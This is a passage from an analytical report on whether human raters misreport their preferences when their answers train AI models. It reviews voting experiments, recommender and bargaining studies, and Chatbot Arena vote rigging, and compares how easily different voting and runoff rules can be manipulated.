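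The share of misaligned votes also depends on how many voters have a reason to desert their favourite. Suppose 10% of voters in a plurality election favour a weak candidate, and half of them desert that candidate. In a runoff with more candidates, suppose 30% favour a weak candidate and only 30% of those desert. Misaligned votes are then 5% of the total under plurality and 9% in the runoff, even though supporters of weak candidates are more loyal in the runoff. Comparing two designs therefore requires both the rate among all voters, which helps predict how far the result will be distorted, and the rate among those with something to gain, which is a better measure of how people behave.

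Researchers disagree about what makes a vote strategic. In the five-candidate experiment, a vote is strategic if it has the highest expected payment, even if it is for the voter's favourite. Many survey studies count only people who vote for someone other than their favourite, whether or not that was their best choice. If voters followed the rule of thumb that predicted 76% of runoff votes, many would count as strategic under the survey definition, but far fewer would under the experiment's.

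### From voters to a panel of raters

The laboratory sessions with 21 voters are closer to a panel of raters than any national election is. One person's vote for a hopeless favourite almost never changes the result of a national election, but in a panel of five it might make the response they like least win. Raters who care which option wins may therefore abandon a weak favourite more readily than the French evidence suggests.

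The main difference between the laboratory participants and most paid raters is that the participants had a stake in the result. In the five-candidate experiment, they lost one euro or dollar for each step between their own position and the winner's. A misreporting rate of 45% would therefore be a poor forecast for ordinary annotation work. It is more relevant to raters who have strong views about the policy in question, or whose bonus depends on the result.

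Raters may also have less definite preferences than laboratory voters. Voters in the laboratory each received a complete ranking, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues found that some raters scored the same response very differently on different occasions. A person who is unsure which response they like best is unlikely to work out how to gain by misreporting it. Inconsistent scoring could still change enough votes to look like compromising.

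The effects of repetition in the laboratory elections apply only partly to raters. Raters on a long contract do similar tasks for weeks, which gives them more practice than four elections in a row. But the laboratory groups faced the same candidates with the same preferences each time, and saw every candidate's score before they voted again, while raters usually get new prompts and see no results. The first election in each series is therefore the closest comparison, and 74% of first-round runoff votes in those elections were sincere. Even then, the voters knew exactly how everyone's preferences were distributed. Raters who know nothing about the others' views could not easily identify a weak option to abandon.

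In politics, parties, polls and campaigns supply much of this knowledge. French parties arrange for candidates to withdraw, and parties in some countries that use transferable votes give their supporters a complete ranking to copy. Voters can then act strategically without calculating anything themselves. Raters normally have no equivalent source, so evidence from national elections cannot show how they would behave if an employer or campaign group began telling them how to answer.

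If a developer shows a panel the first-round scores and asks it to vote again on the same options, the first behaviour to look for is compromising. Support would move from the lowest-scoring options to the top two or three, as it did within four elections in the laboratory. Genuine changes of mind could produce the same shift, so the developer could not tell from the scores alone whether anyone had misreported. It would need a separate record of each person's preferences, collected in a way that could not affect the result.

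## Whether people misreport when they know they are training an algorithm

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether human raters misreport their preferences to steer a model trained with RLHF, or whether members of the public do so in an exercise like Collective Constitutional AI. An and Du write that raters are strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but they rely on Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that raters can gain by misreporting, not on observations of raters. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) looks for false ballots that benefit the voter, but the voters are language models.

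The closest evidence about people comes from recommender systems and from bargaining games in which participants know that an algorithm is learning from them.

### Likes and listening time in a music player

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* and recruited 750 people online to use it. They analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player picked songs at random, regardless of what participants did.

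The groups differed only in the instructions they received. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm was learning their tastes and would recommend songs to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing about how it learned.

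The table shows the average effects in the second session. In the first two columns, the comparison group is people who had no information about how the algorithm learned. The third column compares people who expected recommendations with those who did not.

| | Told that likes count more | Told that listening time counts more | Told to expect recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
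| Songs skipped within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | No clear change | No clear change | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | No clear change | No clear change | Shorter |

People who thought likes mattered more rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered more, though the two groups' instructions differed by only one sentence.

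Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that participants simply did what they thought the researchers wanted. First, each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, which contained no hint about how to behave, yet those who expected recommendations behaved differently on every measure. Second, participants changed behaviour that the instructions had not mentioned, such as giving fewer likes when told about listening time. Third, younger and older participants responded differently, which a common wish to please would not explain. The first two reasons are fairly convincing. The third is weaker, because the only clearly significant age difference was in quick skips, and both age groups rated more songs when they expected recommendations.

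It is less clear that these participants misreported anything. Someone who likes ten songs gives more information by clicking "like" on all ten than on only five, but is sincere either way. The main measure counts likes and dislikes together, so it cannot show whether any were false.

If people had been trying to get better recommendations, knowing which signal the algorithm used should have had the largest effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people brought habits from real music services into the study. Another possibility is that people express themselves through whichever signal they know an algorithm uses, whether or not they gain from it. A developer who tells raters how their scores will be used should therefore expect the scores to change, even if everyone remains honest.

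### False likes and hidden interests

The survey after the music experiment provides better evidence, because some participants described strategic misreporting in the strict sense. One participant hated a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others said they held back likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of similar ones.

Cen and colleagues estimate that about 47% of people behave strategically on real platforms and 28% do not, with 25% unclear. The estimate is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and its results for the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also suggested examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree. And the 47% includes people who used a private browsing window or a second account, which hides a preference without falsifying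 it.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of TikTok users on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks where some AI developers have also found raters. Nearly 60% said they actively shaped their feeds. One respondent watched videos in the "correct" categories to the end even when uninterested, and another hid an interest in religion from TikTok because they preferred to pursue it somewhere less frivolous.

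Haupt and colleagues also modelled this behaviour in two stages. The platform first observes what a new user consumes, then recommends content based on it. The platform and the user share the goal of finding content the user enjoys, but the user can still gain by exaggerating their tastes in the first stage. Someone with minority tastes may skip popular videos they would have liked, so that the platform does not misclassify them as a typical user. As one remedy, the researchers propose telling users that the platform will ignore universally popular content when it learns their tastes.

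People may misreport to help an algorithm learn. A rater who thinks a reward model gives too little weight to accuracy might mark an inaccurate response as much worse than they think it is, without meaning to deceive the developer.

### When the result affects everyone

Changing one's own feed is easier than changing a model that everyone uses. A false like directly affects the recommendations of the person who gave it. In the earlier burying example, one false answer in a pool of 1,000 raters moved the model's behaviour by about a tenth of a percentage point. In the condition p × g > q × l + c, p is close to 1 for one's own feed and very small for a shared model, while the effort c may be similar.

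Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, asked the same 100 US users about both situations:

| | Own recommendations | Other people's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Believed their behaviour affected them | 92 | 57 |
| Had interacted with something to change them | 68 | 20 |
| Had avoided something to change them | 62 | 20 |

Altogether, 32 people had interacted with content, avoided it, or both, to influence other people's feeds. The sample is small and consists of people who take surveys online, but the drop from 68 to 20 is large. An even larger drop would be expected if people acted only for personal gain, because influencing a stranger's feed brings them almost no benefit. Of the 20 who had interacted with content for this purpose, 16 wanted to promote sources they liked or supported on moral grounds. Some of the 20 who had avoided content wanted to limit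 the spread of material they considered harmful.

Raters with moral or political motives are probably the main concern when a developer trains a shared model, and they may organise. Fedorova and colleagues describe campaigns in which users deliberately interact with content they believe a platform suppresses. In a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site for readers, they had 80% of the fans of popular books add a few books by niche authors to their records. Recommendations improved considerably for readers who preferred those authors, and overall accuracy hardly changed. So coordinated misreporting can help a minority that the algorithm serves badly, although a group with worse aims could use the same method.

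### Bargaining with an AI that learns

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject low offers, although accepting would leave them better off.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had participants accept or reject 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, with 213 participants, the researchers told one group that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than a control group did, but rejected higher offers about as often.

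Rejecting unfair offers might make sense for participants who will meet the AI later, because an AI that has learned to make fair offers will pay them more. The second experiment therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. Both training groups again rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. TRIADS, a data science institute at the same university that helped fund the work, reports similar results when participants heard that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

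Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested more directly whether people train AI for their own gain. Participants taught an AI how to respond to offers, and some would later make offers to it. Anyone who wanted money should have accepted low offers, because this paid more right away than rejecting them and also taught the AI to accept low offers later, but participants still rejected them. The researchers conclude that people who train AI in this game rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation.

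Participants in the 2023 experiments had very little money at stake. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round came up, or less than a cent on average. The training groups, unlike the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam in each round. It was meant to remind them that an AI was learning, but it may have made them feel watched.

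The change in behaviour persisted after training ended. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments and finds that people who had trained the AI continued to reject unfair offers in a later session, after hearing that their choices would no longer train anything. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool cautions that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the researchers did not ask about their motives.

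These experiments show that people may act differently when they know they are training an AI, but they are poor evidence of strategic misreporting. The effect does not depend on anyone having something to gain, so a strategyproof rule would not remove it. It is also debatable which behaviour is sincere. A person might accept $3 for themselves and still believe that an AI should offer $5. Developers who collect comparisons for RLHF usually want to know how the AI should behave, and the choices people make when they know they are training it may answer that question better.

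### How diluted influence changes behaviour

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied how much influence each person had over an algorithm's training. Participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner who had no say. The algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st, which determined half of the pair's total earnings. Some participants supplied all of the algorithm's training data, some shared the training with one other person, and some with 99 others.

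People who shared the training made more selfish choices than those who trained the algorithm alone. Another group also trained an algorithm alone, but that algorithm's decision affected a different pair of people. This group had no more personal stake in the decision than people who shared the training with 99 others, yet they behaved like those who trained an algorithm for themselves. Sharing the training therefore seems to make people more selfish by weakening their feeling of responsibility, not by changing what they could earn. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) reach the same conclusion in the published version.

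Dilution thus makes a strategic misreport less worthwhile, but it may also make people care less about what the algorithm learns. In the dividing game, they took more money. In paid rating work, a selfish choice might mean finishing quickly, so the more likely result is low effort, although nobody in this experiment rated AI outputs.

### Rigged votes on a chatbot leaderboard

Dilution offers little protection when one person can vote many times. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models, and it ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. A high rank is good publicity, so a model's developer or supporters could have a strong reason to cheat.

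Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes. The favoured model appeared in only about 1% of comparisons, so gaining a single place by voting only on those could take more than 10,000 interactions. But votes on other pairs can also help the model, because a Bradley–Terry fit links all the scores. When those pairs were included, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve its rank. The researchers warned Chatbot Arena before publishing, and found that the defences they tried still left room for improvement.

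This has the same structure as the burying example, in which B's supporters helped B by giving false answers about A and C. However, a tiny change in scores can change a rank, whereas a trained model's behaviour usually changes more gradually. The simulation shows what determined people could do to a leaderboard, but not how many try or whether a few hundred false comparisons would noticeably change a model trained on millions.

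### Testing a process by adding a later stage

Developers can't count on their usual quality checks to reveal misreporting. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train reward models. Corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal, but standard pairwise accuracy barely changed. A dedicated experiment is more informative, and the cleanest version changes people's reason to misreport while keeping the question the same.

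The earlier panel that chose between drafts A and B provides a design. It had three equal groups, which ranked the options ABC, BCA and CAB. The developer can proceed as follows:

1. Ask each participant privately to rank A, B and C, and promise truthfully that nobody will use this ranking to decide anything.
2. Assign participants at random to two kinds of panel. In one, the majority vote between A and B is final. In the other, the winner then faces C.
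3. Tell both kinds of panel how preferences are divided, and explain the rules without suggesting how to vote.
4. Count how many people vote against their private ranking of A and B.

When the vote between A and B is final, participants have no strategic reason to vote for the option they like less, so any such votes must have another cause. When the winner then faces C in a second vote, participants who prefer A to B and B to C have a reason to vote for B, because only B can beat C. The other two groups still do best by voting sincerely.

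This makes the other two groups a useful check. Mismatches should rise in all three groups if people pay less attention to a first vote because another one follows, but mainly among the ABC participants if people are misreporting strategically. A reasonable estimate of strategic misreporting is therefore the rise among ABC participants minus the average rise in the other two groups.

The design still has weaknesses. ABC participants might vote for B because they want a draft that can win, without working out a strategy, or because the mention of C changed how they think about A. The design also measures what people do when they know everybody's preferences, which raters seldom do. Leaving out step 3 would make the test more realistic, but a null result could then mean either that people were unwilling to misreport or that they could not see how.

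### Randomising whether answers count

A developer can also tell one group that their answers will train the model and another that theirs will not, and then use the answers as it said it would. Comparing the two groups' answers can detect misreporting, including burying and exaggeration, in a process with only one stage.

Comparing answers that count with answers that don't is harder to interpret, because people may also try harder when their answers count. Greater care reduces random errors while strategy adds false answers, so the total number of inaccurate answers could stay the same. The developer should therefore write down beforehand which answers a strategic participant would change, and in which direction. In the burying example, strategy would make B's supporters choose C over A more often when their answers counted, while greater care would make participants choose C less often,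 since almost everyone prefers A.

A shift in the predicted direction would still not prove strategic misreporting. The bargaining experiments suggest that people may apply stricter standards when they know an AI is learning, even when they have nothing to gain. The instructions can also change what people think the question means. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), participants compared clips of a simulated self-driving car, and their preferences changed when the researchers altered what participants believed the car could do. Both groups should therefore read the same description of the model and be offered the same payments, if any, for accuracy.

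Each participant should be in only one condition, because Treiman and colleagues found that the habits people formed while training an AI persisted afterwards. Asking the same person under both conditions could therefore hide a real difference.

### Comparing private and counted answers

The private ranking in the first design can also be used on its own to test for misreporting. Someone who privately prefers A to B but reports the opposite when it counts may have misreported, but they may equally have changed their mind, as people in the study of chatbot memory often did within three days. Wu secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts and found that people failed to notice 91% of the swaps, which suggests that many raters only loosely keep track of what they chose.

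People may change their answers for reasons other than strategy. A study can measure how often this happens by asking a randomly chosen group the private question twice, with the same delay as between the main group's private and counted questions. If 26% of answers change in this group and 31% change in the main group, only the extra five percentage points could be due to strategy.

Private answers can also fail to reveal misreporting. People who distrust the promise of privacy may give the same false answer both times, and people who remember their private answer may repeat it to seem consistent. But people who know a question affects nothing may rush through it, creating mismatches that look like misreporting. To limit these problems, the developer can use the same attention checks for both questions and have an outside organisation hold the private answers.

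### Extreme scores for close rivals

A participant who scores options strategically has most to gain by marking down the one most likely to beat their favourite. Extreme scores alone are weak evidence of this, because some people use the ends of every scale and a careless person may click 0 or 100 throughout. An extreme score given only to a close rival is stronger evidence.

With private scores to compare, the developer can calculate for each participant:

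excess drop = (private − counted score of the close rival) − average of (private − counted score) for the other options, leaving out the favourite

Suppose someone privately gives a strong rival 70 and weaker options 40 and 30. When the scores count, they give the rival 0 and the others 35 and 25. The rival's score drops by 70 and the others by 5 each, so the excess drop is 65. Someone who scored everything more harshly by a similar amount would have an excess drop near zero. Random changes would make the excess drop positive about as often as negative, so the average across participants matters more than any one person's result.

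Without private scores, the developer cannot tell this strategy from honest dislike, because the two leading options may represent opposing values and each side may truly detest the other's favourite. The developer could randomise which rival looks close by showing different groups true results from different small samples of earlier participants. Strategic low scores would vary with the results shown, unlike honest dislike. But some people might also lower their opinion of an option after seeing that others disliked it, so the comparison should include participants who see the results and know that their own scores will not count.

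The timing of answers can help distinguish strategic misreporting from fatigue. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that changes in raters' state may explain some shifts in their answers, and notes that preference datasets often include timestamps. A tired rater's answers should become less reliable on all kinds of pairs as a session goes on, while a strategic rater's false answers should be concentrated on the pairs where misreporting serves the rater's aims.

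### How many participants a test needs

Suppose 5% of participants vote against their private ranking when they have no reason to, and 10% do when a later stage gives them one. The first figure is plausible for simple choices, because 5% of second-round votes in the five-candidate laboratory election went to the less profitable candidate. The usual standards are a 5% risk of seeing a difference when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people needed in each group is then

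n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

Here 0.075 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, and 0.842 corresponds to the 80% chance. The test needs about 870 people in total, nearly as many as took part in Collective Constitutional AI.

The total depends heavily on how noisy the answers are and how many people have something to gain:

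| Mismatch rates compared | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 26% and 31% | 1,279 |
| 5% and 30% | 36 |

The second row adds the same five-point difference to the effect of the unstable preferences in the example above. The third row shows why it helps to study only participants with a reason to misreport. If a fifth of participants have such a reason and a quarter of those act on it, the overall rate rises from 5% to 10%, but the rate among that fifth rises from 5% to 30%. Each group would then need only 36 of them, which means recruiting about 180 people per group instead of 435. The developer can identify them from the private ranking if it collects the ranking before assigning anyone to a group.

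In the test with drafts A, B and C, only a third of participants have the ranking ABC. To detect a rise in their mismatch rate from 5% to 10%, the developer would need 435 of them in each group, or 2,610 participants in total. Measuring the change among the other participants precisely enough to subtract it would require even more.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people required, but not in proportion, because a person who misreports once is likely to do so again. If each person answers m similar questions, and answers from the same person have a correlation of r, the developer needs 435 × (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m people in each group. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.3, each group needs 146 people.

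A small pilot that finds no effect is weak evidence that people report sincerely. With 100 people per group answering one question each, it would miss a real rise in misreporting from 5% to 10% almost three times out of four.

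## Choosing the ballot, the elimination rule and what is shown between rounds

Before anyone answers a question, a developer chooses the ballot, the rule for eliminating options, and what participants learn between rounds. These choices can change how much participants stand to gain by misreporting. The evidence on them comes from proofs, simulated elections and laboratory games, and none of it comes from AI training.

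### What each ballot invites

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) gives a set of preferences useful for comparing ballots. Suppose 100 participants choose among three drafts, A, B and C, of a principle for a chatbot. Forty-nine participants rank them ABC, 24 BAC, 24 BCA and 3 CBA. B is the Condorcet winner, since it would beat A by 51 to 49 and C by 97 to 3.

If each person names one draft, A wins with 49 votes to B's 48. The three CBA participants can prevent this by naming B instead of C, a strategy called compromising. Burying is impossible because the ballot has no lower places for a rival.

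Suppose everyone uses an approval ballot and approves their top two options. B gets 100 approvals and A gets 73. If 28 of A's supporters stop approving B, A wins by 73 to 72. These supporters have only moved the line between approved and unapproved options, as voters did in the five-candidate laboratory experiment.

Suppose people score the options from 0 to 100, giving their favourite 100, their second choice 60 and their last choice 0. B then leads A by 7,920 to 6,340. If 27 of A's supporters lower B's score from 60 to 0, A wins. Each of them now gives A a 100-point margin over B, compared with 40 points from a supporter who scores sincerely.

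With rankings and a Borda count, B leads A by 148 to 122. Again 27 of A's supporters can change the result, this time by ranking C above B. These ballots contain a false preference, which could distort a reward model if the developer reuses the rankings to train one. The share of voters who seem to prefer B to C falls from 97% to 70%. If a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to that pair alone, the gap between their scores drops from 3.48 to 0.85.

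The elimination rule also affects which misreports work. If the developer counts the same rankings by instant runoff, C is eliminated first and B beats A by 51 to 49. A's supporters cannot change this by ranking B lower, because the count ignores lower places on a ballot until the options above them are eliminated. They also cannot get B eliminated early, because B has 48 first places. Green-Armytage proves more generally that if the Condorcet winner is the first choice of more than a third of voters, both the two-round runoff and instant runoff elect it, and no group can overturn the result to its own benefit.

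### Approval with runoff

Participants in a two-round runoff usually choose a single option in the first round, which splits support between similar options. *Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022) studies an alternative in which participants approve as many options as they like, two finalists go through, and a majority vote decides between them.

The obvious rule, which sends the two options with the most approvals to a second vote, may produce finalists that are near-copies of each other. Suppose 45 participants approve only A, 25 approve only B, and 30 approve both but prefer B. A has 75 approvals and B has 55, so both advance, and B wins the second vote by 55 to 45. If somebody adds A2, a light rewording of A, and everyone who approves A also approves A2, the finalists are A and A2, with 75 approvals each. B is eliminated, although a majority prefers it to either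 finalist.

A group that can submit options could do this on purpose without any member misreporting. If a copy is already on the list but slightly behind B, the group can approve both copies and withhold approval from B, even if its members find B acceptable. Near-copies may also appear by accident when one language model drafts all the candidates. Merging similar statements before the vote, as in Collective Constitutional AI, removes much of the problem.

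Another remedy is to choose the finalists as a pair and give less credit for supporters they share:

pair score = approvals of x + approvals of y − α × number who approve both

| Finalists | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A2 | 150 | 112.5 | 75 |
| A and B | 130 | 115 | 100 |

Setting α to 0 picks the two most-approved options, while setting it to 1 picks the pair that gives the most people at least one finalist they approve of. Only setting α to 1 reliably prevents an option and its copy from both becoming finalists, though it can fail if everyone who approves anything approves the same option.

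Delemazure and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can be both monotonic and resistant to copies, even in this limited sense. A developer who chooses a copy-resistant rule therefore has to accept that extra support can sometimes make an option lose. They also prove that no rule of this kind can be strategyproof if it never elects an option that everyone considers worse than another and that someone approves less readily.

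The choice of α can change who reaches the final round. In a poll of about 1,000 people in Grenoble during the 2017 French presidential election, the finalists would have been Hamon and Macron with α at 0, Macron and Mélenchon at ½, and Hamon and Fillon at 1. In a poll from the 2002 election, the finalists were the same under every method tested. A developer should fix α before seeing any ballots, because setting it afterwards could amount to choosing the finalists.

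Approval ballots do not necessarily make a runoff harder to manipulate. Delemazure and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Green-Armytage and Tideman, in which the ordinary two-round runoff was harder to manipulate than approval with runoff.

### How often a group can change the result

Green-Armytage simulated elections to measure how vulnerable each rule is to strategic voting. In each election, he found the winner under sincere voting, then checked for each other option whether the voters who preferred it to the winner could elect it by changing their ballots while everyone else voted sincerely. A rule's score is the share of elections in which at least one such group succeeds.

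The most realistic preferences came from American surveys between 1968 and 2008, in which people rated politicians from 0 to 100. Green-Armytage also ran elections in which every ranking was equally likely. These are less realistic, but they include groups of nine, about the size of a small panel.

| Rule | Survey data, 3 options | Survey data, 6 options | Nine voters, random preferences, 3 options |
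|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 3% | 22% | 14% |
| Two-round runoff | 3% | 28% | 14% |
| Minimax | 28% | 57% | 35% |
| Plurality | 29% | 70% | 39% |
| Borda count | 55% | 92% | 59% |
| Approval | 58% | 88% | 60% |
| Scores | 59% | 93% | 61% |
| Coombs | 66% | 99% | 62% |

Minimax elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. With three options and complete rankings, it picks the same winner as the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, so the minimax row roughly indicates how exposed the Habermas Machine would be to misreporting. Coombs works like instant runoff but removes the option with the most last-place rankings.

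The two runoffs do far better than the rest because they are immune to burying and compromising rarely works under them. Plurality is also immune to burying, but in the three-option survey elections compromising alone could change its result in 29% of cases, compared with 2% under either runoff. Under the Borda count, compromising worked in 20% of cases and burying in 30%. Eliminating options in stages does not by itself protect against misreporting. Coombs also eliminates in stages, but it removes the option most often ranked last, which makes it very vulnerable to burying.

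The advantage of the runoffs shrinks as options are added. In another set of simulations, with 99 voters and 30 options, a group could change the result under instant runoff at least 71% of the time. Designers who put dozens of principles to a single vote should not rely on the 3% figure.

These percentages describe opportunities for manipulation, which a group can use only if it knows all the other ballots and coordinates completely. They don't account for how much the group gains or whether its opponents respond. The approval figures also assume that sincere voters approve every option they like more than average. Delemazure and colleagues cite a study of real voters in which that assumption fitted worst of those compared.

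People need not misreport more under a voting rule that gives them more opportunities to do so. *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting* (Tal, Meir and Gal, 2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment by Bassi in which people misreported significantly more often under plurality than under the Borda count, although Borda gives groups more opportunities to misreport. Perhaps people think of abandoning a weak favourite more readily than of insincerely ranking a strong rival low.

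### Elimination by Borda score

A developer who prefers ranked ballots might remove the option with the lowest Borda score, recalculate the scores, and repeat. This rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. With n participants and k options remaining, the average Borda score is n(k − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 points from each of its k − 1 contests, so its score is above average and it is never removed.

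Green-Armytage proves that compromising cannot succeed under such rules when there is a sincere Condorcet winner. Burying can succeed, but it becomes much harder in the example of 100 participants. If all 49 of A's supporters rank B last, the totals are A 122, B 99 and C 79. A would win an ordinary Borda count, but with elimination, C is eliminated first and B then beats A by 51 to 49.

To succeed, A's supporters have to get B eliminated before C. All 49 must rank B last, and 21 or 22 must also rank C first. If fewer than 20 do, B still wins. If 24 or more do, A is eliminated and C wins, which is the worst result for all of them. A group of raters probably could not manage this without knowing the other ballots almost exactly.

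That is only one example, and other preferences would leave more room for strategic misreporting. The simulations of eight rules did not include Borda elimination, so the table has no comparable percentage for it. *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, 2015) compared 54 rules in three-candidate elections and found that, apart from dictatorial rules, instant runoff and a hybrid called Condorcet–Hare were the most resistant to strategic voting. The hybrid elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise uses instant runoff.

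The hybrid looks like the better choice for a developer who wants rankings and worries about organised groups. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that, for all but a few rules, adding this check for a Condorcet winner cannot make manipulation possible where it was impossible before. The check would also have avoided the result of the five-candidate laboratory experiment, where instant runoff never elected the Condorcet winner.

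### What a single voter can expect to gain

Most raters work alone and cannot get dozens of others to change their ballots. A more relevant measure for them is how much one person, unsure how others will vote, gains on average by casting the best possible ballot instead of a sincere one. Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki calculated this for about 220,000 respondents to 160 election surveys, as they explain in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there* on The Journal of Politics Blog.

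When voters had fairly precise beliefs about the result and few others were strategic, the average benefit of voting strategically was about five times higher under plurality than under instant runoff. The gap widened when beliefs were vaguer and strategic voting was more common. Instant runoff passes your vote to your second choice if your favourite is eliminated, so you usually gain little by abandoning a weak favourite yourself.

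Well-informed voters are a partial exception. When voters had precise beliefs about how others would vote, and everyone else voted sincerely, more of them could gain by misreporting under instant runoff than under plurality, though each could gain less. Members of a small panel who have just seen detailed interim results are in roughly that position.

By contrast, Baltz (2023), in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting election*, finds that the chance of one ballot changing the winner is very similar under the two rules, and suggests that neither therefore encourages strategic voting more than the other. This inference is doubtful, because a decisive ballot can still be sincere, and the incentive to misreport depends on how often a false ballot would do better than the true one. The calculation also treats vote totals in different rounds as independent, which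 Baltz concedes is not entirely reasonable.

Baltz identifies a risk in long ballots. Under instant runoff, ranking one option can cause a different option to win, and more options may create more chances for this. That is a reason to limit how many options people rank.

### Making a misreport hard to compute

Computer scientists have also studied whether an extra round makes a successful misreport harder to work out. A manipulator has to choose ballots that get the right options through the first round and then make the preferred option win the final. The number of possible sets of survivors grows quickly with the number of options. If 16 options are split into eight pairs and one from each pair advances, there are 256 possible sets.

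Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2003 that adding one preliminary round of head-to-head contests, which removes about half the candidates, can make manipulation much harder under a wide range of rules. Narodytska and Walsh later studied elections that use one rule first and another for the runoff. They found that the combined process can be easy or NP-hard to manipulate whatever the difficulty of each rule alone, so two easy rules can form a hard process and two hard rules can form an easy one. *Manipulation Complexity of Same-System Runoff Elections* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) reviews this work.

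Fitzsimmons and colleagues studied runoffs in which both rounds use the same rule. Every combination is again possible in principle. Among well-known rules, they found none that a runoff made easier to manipulate and some that it made harder, including the veto rule, under which each voter in effect votes against one option. Plurality stayed easy to manipulate, even if voters could change their ballots for the runoff.

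These results do not fully carry over to AI training. In the last two studies, a runoff takes place only when several options tie for first place, whereas a developer would normally hold one between the top two whether or not they tied. NP-hardness also concerns how the required computation grows as an election gets larger. With four options there are only 24 possible rankings, so one participant who knew the other ballots could check them all on a laptop.

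The earlier objection that NP-hardness concerns only the worst cases applies here too. Fitzsimmons and colleagues acknowledge that fast approximate methods often do very well on election problems. They answer that if such a method made fewer than exponentially many errors on even one NP-hard problem, a widely held belief in complexity theory would be false. This gives limited reassurance, because the number of possible inputs is also exponential, so exponentially many errors can still be a tiny share of them. For example, a method could fail on 2⁵⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs that are 100 bits long and still err on only about one in a million billion.

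Green-Armytage's simulations suggest that manipulation takes very little computation anyway. He tested a crude strategy in which the group ranks its preferred challenger first and the sincere winner last. Averaged over his three sources of preferences, this worked in 95% of the cases where any manipulation was possible. It worked in 67% of such cases under instant runoff, one of the NP-hard rules, and in 55% under the two-round runoff. Many of the remaining cases probably required pushover.

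In a laboratory experiment, Dellis and Kröger (2024) found that the complexity of instant runoff impeded strategic voting, but that voters tended to adopt a rule of thumb instead of voting sincerely. A developer who makes the process confusing may therefore get answers that are neither strategic nor sincere.

### Showing people a poll

Interim results show raters how others voted, which most would not otherwise know. Tal and colleagues tested how people use such information by paying online workers to vote among three candidates after seeing a poll. Participants received 10 cents if their assigned favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing if their last choice won. The 134 participants cast 2,379 votes in simulated electorates of 103, 1,009 or 10,007 voters.

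The researchers set aside people who voted almost at random and people who always chose their favourite. The table shows how the rest voted in the electorate of 1,009.

| What the poll showed | How people voted |
|---|---|
| Favourite in first place | 92% chose their favourite |
| Favourite in second place | 70% chose their favourite |
| Favourite last, second choice in second place | 64% chose their second choice |
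| Favourite last, second choice in first place | 73% chose their second choice |

The computer assigned preferences at random, so the large differences between rows come from the poll. Yet a single vote was very unlikely to change the result in an electorate this size, and the participants' earnings hardly depended on how they voted. They mostly reacted to the order of the candidates in the poll and paid little attention to the margins. A developer who hides the vote counts but still shows who is ahead would therefore probably prevent little of this behaviour.

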